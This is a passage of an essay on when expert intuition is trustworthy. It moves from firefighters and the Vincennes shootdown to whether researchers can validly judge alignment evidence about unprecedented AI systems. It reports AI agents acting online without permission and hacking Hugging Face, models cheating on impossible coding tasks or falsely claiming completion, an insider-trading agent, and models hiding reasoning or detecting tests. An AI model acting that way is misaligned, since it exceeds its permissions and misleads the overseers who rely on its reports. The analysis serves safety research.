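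Sieck and colleagues conclude that their data appear to support the model. It would be hard to find data that didn't, since the model covers both people who change their minds and people who explain the evidence away. A stricter test would have to predict which a person will do. The model still usefully describes how a competent person can see a warning sign and fail to recognize it.

The commander at the plastics factory fire, for example, could see only the front section of the building and didn't know about the much larger wing behind it. A captain on the roof reported that the fire at the back was getting out of hand. The two men were not used to working together, and the captain felt the commander didn't take the report seriously. The captain had to climb down and repeat it face to face before the commander would reconsider.

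On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used, and headed towards the ship. The crew had less than five minutes to respond. Intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the airfield. The crew mistook the aircraft, an airliner, for an F-14 and shot it down, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

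The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. He traces the mistake to a military identification signal that the ship's equipment picked up at least once, possibly from another aircraft. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the military identification. Later a crewman reported that the aircraft was descending, as it might in an attack, although the ship's sensors had correctly recorded it climbing. The crew also thought it was flying at the speed of a fighter, but the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that it was flying slowly.

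The investigators could not explain the error about altitude. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a mix-up over the numbers that the ships' computers used to track aircraft. The Vincennes's captain asked about the contact by its original number, which the system had since reassigned to a US Navy jet. He was told it was descending, which was true of the jet. The captain of a nearby ship, the USS Sides, was watching the airliner on his own radar. He saw it climbing steadily, with no electronic emissions typical of an F-14, and judged it to be a civilian flight. He assumed the Vincennes had better information than he did, so he didn't pass this on.

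The chairman doubted that either mistake had decided the outcome. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have treated it the same way. He gave little weight to the aircraft's position in a civilian air corridor, because an attacker might use one as cover. He also thought the absence of a military signal would have meant little, because an attacker might hide his identity.

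Both points are true, but this is also how people explain away evidence that doesn't fit. A cue can favour one explanation even if it is possible under the other. The rule for combining such evidence is

new odds of an airliner = old odds × (chance of the cue from an airliner / chance of the cue from an attacker)

Air corridors covered more than half of the Gulf. Suppose that airliners stay in a corridor 95 per cent of the time and attackers are in one 50 per cent of the time. Finding an aircraft in a corridor then nearly doubles the odds that it is an airliner, and three independent cues of this strength would multiply the odds by about seven. Someone who dismisses each cue as inconclusive is left with the original odds. An airliner on that route would have come from Bandar Abbas and headed for the ship, both of which seemed hostile.

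This calculation doesn't prove that the captain should have held his fire, because the odds also depend on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. He had no safe choice like leaving the house, since wrongly firing or wrongly holding fire could kill hundreds of people. The chairman concluded that firing was the only prudent course and that Iran was mainly to blame, but as head of the country's armed forces he wasn't a neutral judge of its navy. The captain of the Sides reached the right answer from the same aircraft's behaviour, so useful cues were available, though he wasn't in the gunfight.

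Vidulich and Tsang give a different example, the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilots had 26,000 flight hours between them, but they failed to recognise that the aircraft was outside the limits for a safe approach, so they did not carry out the procedure for that situation. The officers at the pumping station, by contrast, saw the problem but had no known response to it.

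Vidulich and Tsang cite Clewley and Nixon's view that pilots who train mainly on typical events may not recognise untypical ones. This is only a plausible after-the-fact explanation of one crash, and the total of 26,000 hours doesn't show how much the pilots had practised that kind of approach. A simulator experiment that Stephen Casner and colleagues published in 2013 provides better evidence. Airline pilots responded well to emergencies presented the way they had practised them, but less consistently when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

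### Departing from procedure

Fire services can't write a procedure for every situation, so UK guidance lets commanders depart from standard procedures in some circumstances, such as when a life is at stake. Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, tested whether commanders use this discretion as intended. Forty-three commanders from 15 fire services, with an average of 16 years in command, each handled two simulated incidents.

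In one incident, five children had fallen down a remote sinkhole. The standard procedure was to call in a specialist rescue team, but the guidance allowed a commander to act sooner, for example by sending a crew down two ladders tied together. The other incident was a fire in a high-rise flat with little risk to life, where the standard procedure was enough. A commander who departed from it might send in one crew to fight the fire without a second crew to protect them.

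| | Used discretion at the flat | Followed procedure at the flat | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used discretion at the sinkhole | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Followed procedure at the sinkhole | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| All | 23 | 20 | 43 |

The researchers thought commanders should use discretion at the sinkhole and follow procedure at the flat. Only five commanders did so, while more than three times as many did the reverse.

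Whether commanders departed from procedure seems to have depended more on the incident than on the person. The table shows no sign that some commanders use discretion everywhere and others never do. The four groups are about the size we would expect (5, 5, 18 and 15) if each commander's choice at the sinkhole were unrelated to the choice at the flat. Four of the 11 more senior commanders did use discretion both times, compared with one of the other 32, but these numbers are very small.

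Butler and colleagues think stress is the likely reason, because laboratory studies have found that people under stress fall back on rules. A blood test that measures how well white blood cells respond to a chemical challenge showed signs of stress after the sinkhole but not after the flat fire. The commanders' own ratings differed much less, averaging 6.6 out of 10 at the end of the sinkhole incident and 6.2 at the end of the fire. The researchers do not report testing whether the most stressed commanders were the ones who stuck to procedure, as we would expect if stress were the reason.

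Familiarity could explain the same result. A commander who has dealt with many fires in flats may see a step he thinks he can skip and imagine how the rest would go. At a sinkhole, no alternative comes to mind, so he follows the written procedure. If this is right, experts improvise more readily in familiar situations than in new ones, where they may need to improvise most. The experiment can't separate the effects of stress and familiarity, because the sinkhole was both more stressful and less routine.

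Butler and colleagues scored whether commanders departed from procedure, not whether the rescue would have worked. One way to use discretion at the sinkhole was to lower a firefighter on equipment that couldn't pull him back up, which might have left the specialists with another person to rescue. Some of the 33 commanders who waited may therefore have made the better decision. The 23 departures at the flat are harder to defend, because the commanders had been told the risk to life was low, and leaving out the second crew put the first in more danger.

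### Whether varied experience helps

In 1986 the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished two kinds of expertise. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately but have trouble when the task changes. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, so they can modify them or invent new ones. Hatano and Inagaki expected adaptive expertise to develop when people practise on varied tasks, can experiment without a heavy penalty, and work among others who value understanding as well as quick results.

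Long practice at a task can even become a handicap when the task changes. In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had people play bridge against a computer and then altered the rules. When they changed the rule for who leads the next trick, the experts' play suffered more than the beginners', because the experts had built more habits around the old rule.

Susan Barnett and Barbara Koslowski tested adaptive expertise more directly in 2002. They gave restaurant managers and business consultants unfamiliar problems about running restaurants. The consultants did better, although they had never managed a restaurant, and they relied more on general reasoning about causes. This fits Hatano and Inagaki's theory, because consultants work with many kinds of business. However, consultants also analyse written problems for a living and may have had a different education, so the comparison can't show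 how much of their advantage came from the variety of their work.

To isolate the effect of varied practice, researchers have to assign it to some people and not others. In a 1978 experiment, Robert Kerr and Bernard Booth had eight-year-olds practise throwing beanbags at a target, some from three feet and others from two and four feet. When all the children then threw from three feet, those who had practised at two and four feet were more accurate than those who had practised at three. Later experiments on varied practice have had mixed results.

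Varied experience can therefore improve performance on a new task, but the best-controlled evidence comes from tasks that are only slightly new. The children already knew distances of two and four feet, so they could interpolate to three. A commander who has fought fires in small and large houses may be able to do the same in a medium-sized one. But a skyscraper with unprotected supports is outside the range of his experience, and none of these studies tested anything comparable.

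## Whether anyone can have valid intuitions about new alignment evidence

An AI system more capable than any before it is outside everybody's experience, much as the skyscraper with unprotected supports is outside the firefighters'. Before its developer releases it, people look at test results, transcripts and measurements of its internal workings. They quickly form an impression that the system seems fine or that something about it is off. If Kahneman and Klein are right about when intuition deserves trust, there is a short argument that nobody has earned trust in these impressions:

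1. A fast intuition deserves trust only if it comes from valid cues that people have learned through prompt, clear feedback.
2. Nobody can observe in advance whether a system more capable than any before it is safe, and there are no past cases of this kind with known answers.
3. Lessons from weaker systems carry over only if the same cues keep their meaning in stronger ones, and nobody knows whether they do.

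It follows that nobody has shown that they have valid intuitions about whether such a system is safe.

This removes a reason to trust an intuition, but it doesn't show that the intuition is false. Suppose two experienced researchers read the same results, and one feels that the new system is safe while the other feels it is dangerous. One of them is right, perhaps for good reasons, but neither has a track record that a third person could use to decide whom to believe. Someone who stops trusting a hunch that the system is safe has also not gained a reason to think it is dangerous.

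### Why experience has not supplied the answer

People can learn from feedback that others received, but only if somebody has seen the outcome, and nobody has yet seen how a system far more capable than today's behaves.

The good outcomes of past model releases are weak evidence of who judges safety well. Each leading model was more capable than any before it when it came out, and the world found out how it behaved after its developers had judged it safe enough to release. But people could still read and check most of what those systems did, and the systems were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, so a careless judgment would usually have turned out as well as a careful one.

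People do get feedback about smaller failures. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that over two months the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents went online without permission and did things nobody had approved. Swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a software platform. Anyone who had felt sure that such agents would stay within their limits learned from this. But people learn only from incidents they discover, and a more capable system might be better at avoiding detection.

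There are also few cases to learn from. A cue that is right 80 per cent of the time takes about 20 cases to confirm. A developer that releases four major models a year would need five years to collect that many, and the models would change in the meantime.

Experience with weaker systems would make up for this if the cues meant the same thing in later systems. Suppose one system in five is misaligned. Researchers who read transcripts find suspicious reasoning in 80 per cent of misaligned systems and 5 per cent of sound ones, so clean transcripts lower the chance of misalignment from 20 per cent to 5. Then suppose a later generation hides its reasoning better, and researchers find suspicious reasoning in only 10 per cent of the misaligned systems. Clean transcripts then lower the chance only to 19 per cent. The researchers would read the same kind of text and feel just as reassured, like the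 nurse from the adult ward who thinks a sick infant looks normal. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for systems that don't exist yet.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The fullest recent statement of the problem comes from the AI Security Institute, a research body of the British government. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan to have AI agents take over more and more of alignment research. Each generation of agents would work with human researchers to study the next one and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developer would deploy the new agents, which would then help to assess their successors.

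Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could end in catastrophe even if no agent sabotages the work, because people might believe a convincing but mistaken assessment. The core of their argument applies equally to research that humans do alone.

They borrow a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks don't, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answers. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people rarely misjudge whether a picture shows a bus, though it is hard to specify what makes it show one. Others are "hard to supervise", meaning that human judgment about them is systematically flawed.

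Research on making AI more capable mostly has clear targets. A team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and tries again. In alignment, the outcome that matters is whether a deployed model will do something harmful, and researchers can't safely let a powerful system do serious damage to find out. They therefore measure proxies, such as answers to honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and the behaviour of weaker models deliberately given a flaw. They then have to judge, without a clear measure of success, how much these results reveal about the system they care about. Without outcomes to compare with the proxies, they can't calculate how predictable the environment is (*R*ₑ in the lens model).

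Scientists in other fields have judged badly too. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, and gave it up because of Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think science usually recovers from such errors because people keep testing ideas and discarding the ones that fail. Citing Kahneman and Klein, they add that this works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. In alignment, the correction might come too late, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

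Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, and some parts of it are better supported than others. Testing a dangerous system by letting it do harm is clearly unsafe. But they don't measure how often alignment researchers misjudge evidence, so their claim that people do this systematically rests largely on the history of other sciences. The case against trusting intuition needs only the weaker claim that nobody has shown these judgments to be good.

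Bowkis and colleagues also explain how signs of good research could become less reliable. Developers train AI agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss. A reviewer may have learned from human papers that clear, careful writing goes with careful work, and then encounter well-written papers whose research is careless. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

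Current agents already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29 per cent of samples that it had finished. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues think some of the worst mistakes could happen when many results are combined into an overall safety assessment. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the agent is very probably fine, but if they all rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and that theory is wrong, they could all be wrong together.

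Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose you start with a 50 per cent chance that the agent is scheming, and it then passes ten tests, each from a different paper. If a paper's main assumption is true, a sound agent always passes the paper's test and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the assumption is false, every agent passes. Each assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false.

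If the papers make ten separate assumptions, the chance that a scheming agent would pass everything is

(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0025

and the chance that this agent is scheming falls to about 0.25 per cent. If they all make the same assumption, the chance that a scheming agent would pass everything is

0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.10

and the chance that this one is scheming falls only to about 9 per cent. A thousand more papers with the same assumption would hardly lower it further.

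Ten clean results would probably feel equally convincing in both cases, just as Kahneman felt sure of a soldier when all his observations fitted together. The formula helps only someone who knows which assumptions the papers share, and some of these may be hard to see. For example, human reviewers may all have the same bias. A new ability can also undermine many papers at once. If a system learned to influence its own training, every result that depended on this not happening would become doubtful.

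Quick impressions may enter such an assessment directly. Bowkis and colleagues note that people could even make the assessment implicitly, by surveying research staff. They cite a survey that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Showing that something will not happen

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, traces the difficulty to two differences between alignment and ordinary AI research. Most AI papers show what a system can do, while alignment researchers have to show what it won't do, even when someone tries to make it. Most AI papers also report average performance, while safety depends on the worst cases. A benchmark score of 99.9 per cent would be excellent in most of AI, but for safety the one failure in a thousand matters most. Researchers whose instincts come from ordinary machine learning may therefore give too much weight to average scores.

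Aircraft engineers face a similar problem and aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't propose such a target for AI, because nobody has the failure rates or the list of possible failures needed to calculate one, and AI systems keep changing.

When researchers can't get feedback from real outcomes, they can at least try to break one another's results. Navaie coded ten alignment papers to see how often this happens. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and nine seriously discussed their own limitations.

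The 95 per cent confidence interval for zero papers out of ten runs up to 27.8 per cent, and Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common. That conclusion is too confident, because Navaie was the only coder and a paper can't cite a later replication. A fairer count would include later papers that tested each result. Navaie calls the ten papers a pilot and is working on a larger study with a second coder.

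### Five judgments in alignment work

Most of the judgments alignment researchers make each day are narrower than whether an unprecedented system is safe. Because expertise is usually fractionated, researchers may be skilled at some of these judgments and not at others. No study has measured the validity of these tasks, so the table gives rough estimates based on the cues and feedback available in each.

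| Judgment | Valid cues | Feedback | Grounds for trusting a quick answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a training run is failing | Many, such as logs and error curves | Minutes to days, and the fix either works or doesn't | Good, after long practice |
| How a small experiment will turn out | Some, from similar experiments | Hours to weeks, and clear if the researcher wrote down a prediction | Moderate, and easy to check |
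| Whether a suspicious transcript shows bad behaviour | Good while people can follow what the model did | Often quick for open misbehaviour, but missing for whatever nobody noticed | Moderate for today's models |
| What motive lay behind the behaviour | Uncertain, since one act can fit several motives | Indirect, from changing the situation and trying again | Weak |
| Whether a whole safety assessment is right | Unknown for systems more capable than any so far | None before deployment, and perhaps too late afterwards | None so far |

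A researcher can correctly observe what a model did but misjudge why. In an experiment by Apollo Research, a colleague gave a trading agent running on ChatGPT a tip about a coming merger and warned that using it might be insider trading. Another colleague wrote that everyone was counting on the agent. The agent noted the pressure and bought 2,000 shares. Many readers would see a dishonest AI, but Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, sees a subordinate doing what its managers wanted while letting them deny that they had asked for it.

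He points out that this behaviour almost disappeared when the instructions strongly discouraged it, and that its rate rose to almost 100 per cent when they strongly encouraged it. This is good evidence against the idea that the model would trade illegally whatever it was told. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do if it had clear instructions but could ignore them undetected.

People also disagree about the motive behind the Hugging Face attack, although everyone knows that it happened. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes one camp that sees such agents as independent intelligences that threaten human existence and another that sees them as overhyped business software. Its two authors, who say they have no special knowledge of AI, find little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but they accept that the agents violated instructions and covered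 up cheating. An incident can therefore give clear feedback on what a system can do but leave its motive unclear.

The rows of the table are also less separate than they look. Bowkis and colleagues observe that work that seems crisp involves many judgment calls. Someone who searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to put the model in and how to interpret the result. An error in any of these decisions can affect the whole safety assessment.

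### Taste trained on quick experiments

"Research taste" is the judgment that guides open-ended research choices, such as which problem to work on, which odd result to pursue and which experiment will convince people. Experienced researchers plausibly have a lot of it. They may run hundreds of small experiments and learn within days how each turned out, and a good mentor can correct them even sooner. This practice probably has some value when they assess new alignment evidence.

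A researcher's intuition is most reliable on questions like those that trained it. Researchers may need months or years to find out whether a whole project was a good idea, and they complete few projects in that time. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, moved from trying to reverse-engineer them to more practical work that it can test on proxy tasks with today's models. The change suggests that being good at experiments isn't enough to settle which large goal to pursue, though it doesn't prove that the original plan was a mistake. The new approach should give the team faster feedback, but only on the proxy tasks.

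Even on measurable problems, an experienced researcher's first idea may bring only a small improvement. Anthropic, citing Bowkis and colleagues, chose to study automated research on problems that an objective benchmark can score, such as reducing deception. It asked six experienced safety researchers to propose methods for making a small model less deceptive, and their methods closed an average of 20 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. Claude closed 85 per cent on average, and in one run it made more than 150 attempts.

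The human researchers had no chance to revise their proposals, so Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison between them and Claude. The lower figure is still a rough measure of what expert taste achieved on one problem without feedback. AI researchers' predictions, when scored for accuracy, test taste more directly, although they too concern results that somebody can check.

Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, plays down the importance of taste, saying that decisions based on it take up only a very small share of the time his field spends on research. He suggests that if AI researchers lack taste, they could try many ideas, keep the most interesting results and replicate them many times. Replication would help identify flukes, but it can't reveal that an experiment measures the wrong thing. The most important decision can also take very little time, as when a commander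 decides in a few seconds to send a crew into a building.

### Noticing that something is wrong

The ability to notice that something is off might carry over to new systems even if more detailed knowledge doesn't. The captain who left the hot, quiet house didn't know there was a fire in the basement. Someone who has read thousands of transcripts might likewise notice that a new model's answers are strange before they can explain how.

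This is a good reason to take alarm seriously, especially when the response is only to look more closely. It is a much weaker reason to relax when nothing seems strange. Unlike a fire, which can't adjust to what the captain expects, a misaligned system might behave well because it has detected a test.

Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the misaligned behaviour found so far has been easy to detect. He observes that the models wrote their bad intentions in their chain of thought (their written reasoning), made little effort to hide them, and showed them in scenarios that researchers had invented. He also sees evidence that models are getting better at telling when they are being tested. If this continues, people who learned from the obvious cases may look for signs that dangerous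 cases lack.

Correcting the obvious cases could make the remaining ones harder to notice. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, written with Westover and Khandelwal, considers developers who repeatedly correct AI agents that drift out of alignment, but can correct only the drift they detect. Suppose they have 1,000 agents. In each round, 10 per cent of the aligned agents drift, and the developers find and fix 90 per cent of those. After 20 rounds, about 180 agents are misaligned without anyone knowing.

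That calculation assumes that a hidden fault never goes away on its own, which may be too pessimistic. The post also acknowledges that developers could reduce the drift or improve their detectors faster than undetected faults accumulate. But if they do neither, a clean inspection becomes weaker evidence each year that there is no fault, while the inspectors gain experience and probably confidence.

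### How far present models inform judgment of later ones

Perhaps later systems will resemble present ones closely enough for experience to carry over. Researchers who know present models well disagree about this.

Garriga-Alonso thinks experience so far is very informative. He argues that models learn what is good and bad from the human text they are trained on, and that further training has mostly made them better at following their developers' intentions. In late 2025, he wrote that nobody had ever seen models scheme to take over the world, even though people could read their reasoning. He expects developers to use each aligned model to help supervise a more capable successor, and concludes that "the tools we have now will probably suffice." Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his view that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK."

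Hubinger agrees that most present models are pretty well aligned but infers much less from it. Training has accidentally produced misaligned personalities, and he writes that "the version of this problem that we've encountered so far is the easy version", because people can read a transcript, see what went wrong and fix it. They could no longer count on recognising a bad transcript from a system smarter than they are.

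He still gives weight to experience, however. In early 2024, he thought there was a 5 to 10 per cent chance that simply training larger models to predict text would make them catastrophically misaligned. By late 2025, much larger models had not shown this problem, and he lowered the figure to between 1 and 5 per cent. He had been more worried about training models to achieve long-term results in the real world, such as running a company, because this rewards them for gaining resources and power. He had put that risk at 20 to 25 per cent and still considered it the most serious. Developers had done little training of this kind, so he had hardly any experience that could change his mind.

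Leike's position is between these two. Anthropic measures alignment by having one AI try to make a model misbehave and another judge the result. Its models improved a great deal on this imperfect measure during 2025. But Leike writes that developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. He hopes developers will never have to judge a superhuman system directly, and will only need to build an AI alignment researcher about as good as themselves, whose work they could still follow, and let it solve the harder problem. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, told Transformer, "Once the models are qualitatively very superhuman, lots of stuff starts breaking down."

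Much of this disagreement depends on whether each new system will be similar enough to the last for the same cues to work. Small steps make this more plausible, but a long series of them is still risky. If each generation's assessment of the next has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance of getting ten in a row right is about 60 per cent. Developers could recover from a mistake they notice, as Garriga-Alonso expects, but missing one would be worse because a misaligned generation would then help to assess its successor.

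Garriga-Alonso's claim is also narrower than the title of his essay suggests. In his profile on the website of the research programme MATS, he says alignment is solved "for models in the current paradigm". He says researchers will have to forecast what later models will be like and solve problems before they come up. Such a forecast can't be recognition in Simon's sense, because nobody has memories of later models to draw on.

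Experts' estimates of the danger also differ widely. According to Transformer, in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Hubinger in September put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. The two estimates were made at different times and perhaps cover different periods, so they don't necessarily conflict. Nobody will be able to use them to find out who has the better judgment, because both are compatible with humanity surviving, and extinction would leave nobody to check them.

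### Slow analysis without a track record

Nobody has validated slow analysis of new AI systems any more than fast intuition about them. A six-month, 300-page safety assessment still ends in a judgment about a system whose behaviour nobody has seen. Distrust of intuition therefore doesn't by itself justify trusting deliberation.

The evidence that formulas beat clinicians doesn't help much here. Researchers had to know which parolees reoffended before they could tell that a formula predicted reoffending better. Formulas like Goldberg's can be built without knowing the right answers, but they only make judgments more consistent. If a researcher's policy for reading alignment evidence has no validity, applying it consistently will only repeat the same wrong answers.

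Some researchers hope to make hard judgments easier by splitting them into parts. Bowkis and colleagues think this helps if people can judge the parts more accurately than the whole. But some parts will remain fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to a new model. Existing methods also don't reliably combine answers that share assumptions. Leike reports that his team focused much of its 2025 research in this area on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress.

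Even without a track record, slow analysis has the advantage that other people can inspect it. A critic can read a written assessment and discover that the ten papers it relies on share one assumption, but can't do the same with a feeling that the model is fine. People can also test some parts of the analysis separately, for example by checking a proof or counting how often a detector finds flaws deliberately trained into a model.

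A long analysis can make people more confident without giving them more evidence. Someone who already feels that a system is safe may spend months collecting reasons to think so, and readers may then take the analysis as independent support for the hunch that produced it.

Navaie proposes eight principles intended to make this harder, including publishing plans and data, reporting failures, keeping a list of what remains uncertain, and having outsiders try to break any major safety claim. The strictest requirements apply to claims that a developer uses to justify deployment. The aim is "auditability", meaning that other people can reconstruct a safety claim and dispute it. Navaie does not promise that research done this way will certify a system as safe.

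In a trial, raters who scored eight papers against these principles agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), which shows that people can apply the principles consistently. Testing whether papers that score well are also right more often would require knowing which of their claims turned out to be true.

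## How well AI researchers have predicted results in their own field

AI researchers often predict something that an experiment then settles, such as which of two training methods will score higher. A few studies have checked how accurate these predictions are. They can't cover undetected mistakes about alignment, which are the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues most. Most of the studies gave people minutes, hours or months to think, so they tested considered prediction rather than fast intuition. If experts predict badly even after thinking, their first impressions are probably no better, but good considered predictions would be only weak evidence for trusting a first impression.

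### A surprise about fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a narrower set of examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers expect this to change how the model does the kind of task in those examples and little else. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, only on code with security holes, it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Broad bad behaviour that follows narrow fine-tuning is called emergent misalignment.

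Other researchers took a survey before the result came out. Turner and colleagues, who published follow-up experiments later in 2025, wrote that the survey showed the result was highly unexpected. The timing matters because people who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted it.

But the survey can't show how often alignment researchers are wrong. Suppose they correctly predict the results of 95 experiments out of 100. The five surprises will get most of the attention, and a survey about any one of them will find that the experts were wrong. Measuring their accuracy would require predictions about many experiments, including those with unsurprising results. Such a survey is also not a clean test of intuition, because people can answer from a first impression or after long thought.

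Later work has made it less clear what the researchers should have predicted. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein to reproduce the effect in 12 models that anyone can download. Only two became misaligned consistently across repeated training runs, and the effect was concentrated in the largest models. In another study, by Dickson, well under 1 per cent of answers were misaligned, though this was about ten times the rate before fine-tuning. A prediction that little would happen would have been wrong for GPT-4o but right for most of the 12 models.

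The effect also depends on details that forecasters would be unlikely to mention. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reported that a few good examples seemed to cure deliberately misaligned models almost at once. It later traced the quick cure largely to a difference in answer length in the training data. After the lengths were evened out, the models could be made misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

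People may even disagree about whether a prediction has come true. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* counts a case as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning increases bad behaviour on questions outside the subject of the training, the bad content is also outside that subject, and the model hasn't simply become less capable. A model damaged by fine-tuning may give strange answers that look malicious. The measured rate also depends on the judge that grades the answers and the threshold the researchers set. Alignment researchers trying to learn from this surprise therefore get much less clear feedback than weather forecasters, who find out whether it rained.

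Better cues may exist inside the models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned it would be on particular questions afterwards. If this holds up, the outcome was partly predictable, but from measurements that nobody could get from a description of the experiment.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

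Ordinary machine learning has many more predictions with known answers. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of research ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The task was to predict which idea had done better on most of the paper's tests.

Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, judged the pairs of ideas, with five researchers assigned to each of five topics. About two-thirds had published on their topic. For each pair, they read descriptions without results, chose an idea and wrote down a reason, which took nine minutes on average. They had time to deliberate, though much less than the months a researcher might spend on a project.

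Wen and colleagues built an AI system from GPT-4.1, trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, and compared it with the researchers. The system could also search older papers.

| Who predicted | Right out of 45 pairs | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| AI system | 29 | 64.4% |

The majority vote of the five experts was no more accurate than chance. If each expert had been right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority would have been right 68 per cent of the time. Each expert agreed with the majority on 75 per cent of the pairs, only slightly more than the 69 per cent expected if all five had tossed coins. They seem to have been mostly guessing rather than sharing a mistaken theory.

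The 60 per cent in the second row is the accuracy of the best expert on each topic, picked after Wen and colleagues had seen the scores. They call this figure a ceiling. If five people guessed by tossing a coin for each of nine pairs per topic, the best of them would be right about 69 per cent of the time on average, so the 60 per cent doesn't show that a few experts predict unusually well.

However, 45 pairs is a small sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the majority vote runs from about 35 to 63 per cent, so the experts may have had modest skill. The interval for the AI system runs from about 50 to 77 per cent, so its lead could also be partly luck. The system was right 77 per cent of the time on the full set of 1,585 pairs, so these 45 were probably harder than usual, and the experts might have done better on the full set.

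GPT-4.1 was right about half the time before it was trained on past outcomes, and 77 per cent of the time afterwards. The environment must therefore offer valid cues in the descriptions, which the experts hadn't learned to use. Mathematical complexity seems to have misled them. Wen and colleagues report that people often chose the more complex idea when it was the worse one. This may be another case of answering an easier question, such as which idea sounds more impressive.

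Perhaps experts could learn the valid cues with the same practice. At nine minutes a pair, working through 6,000 pairs and checking each answer would take about 900 hours, less than half a year of full-time work. Nobody in the study tried this, so the results show only how well researchers predict after ordinary experience.

Wen and colleagues can't rule out that their system relies on superficial features of the descriptions. To see whether it could handle ideas that had never appeared online, they tested it on 33 unpublished ones, each paired with an existing method. It judged 21 of the 33 pairs correctly (64 per cent), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time. In a later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), smaller models trained on past results predicted at least as well as the leading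 general models. That study too covers only language processing, and it draws on public leaderboards that may contain errors.

### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested programmers' predictions about their own work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, mostly bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. After the study, they estimated how much AI had helped.

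METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning to forecast the result. It gave them a detailed description of the study and paid them more for more accurate forecasts, up to $50 or $100. The table shows what each figure would mean for a task that takes two hours without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 73 minutes |
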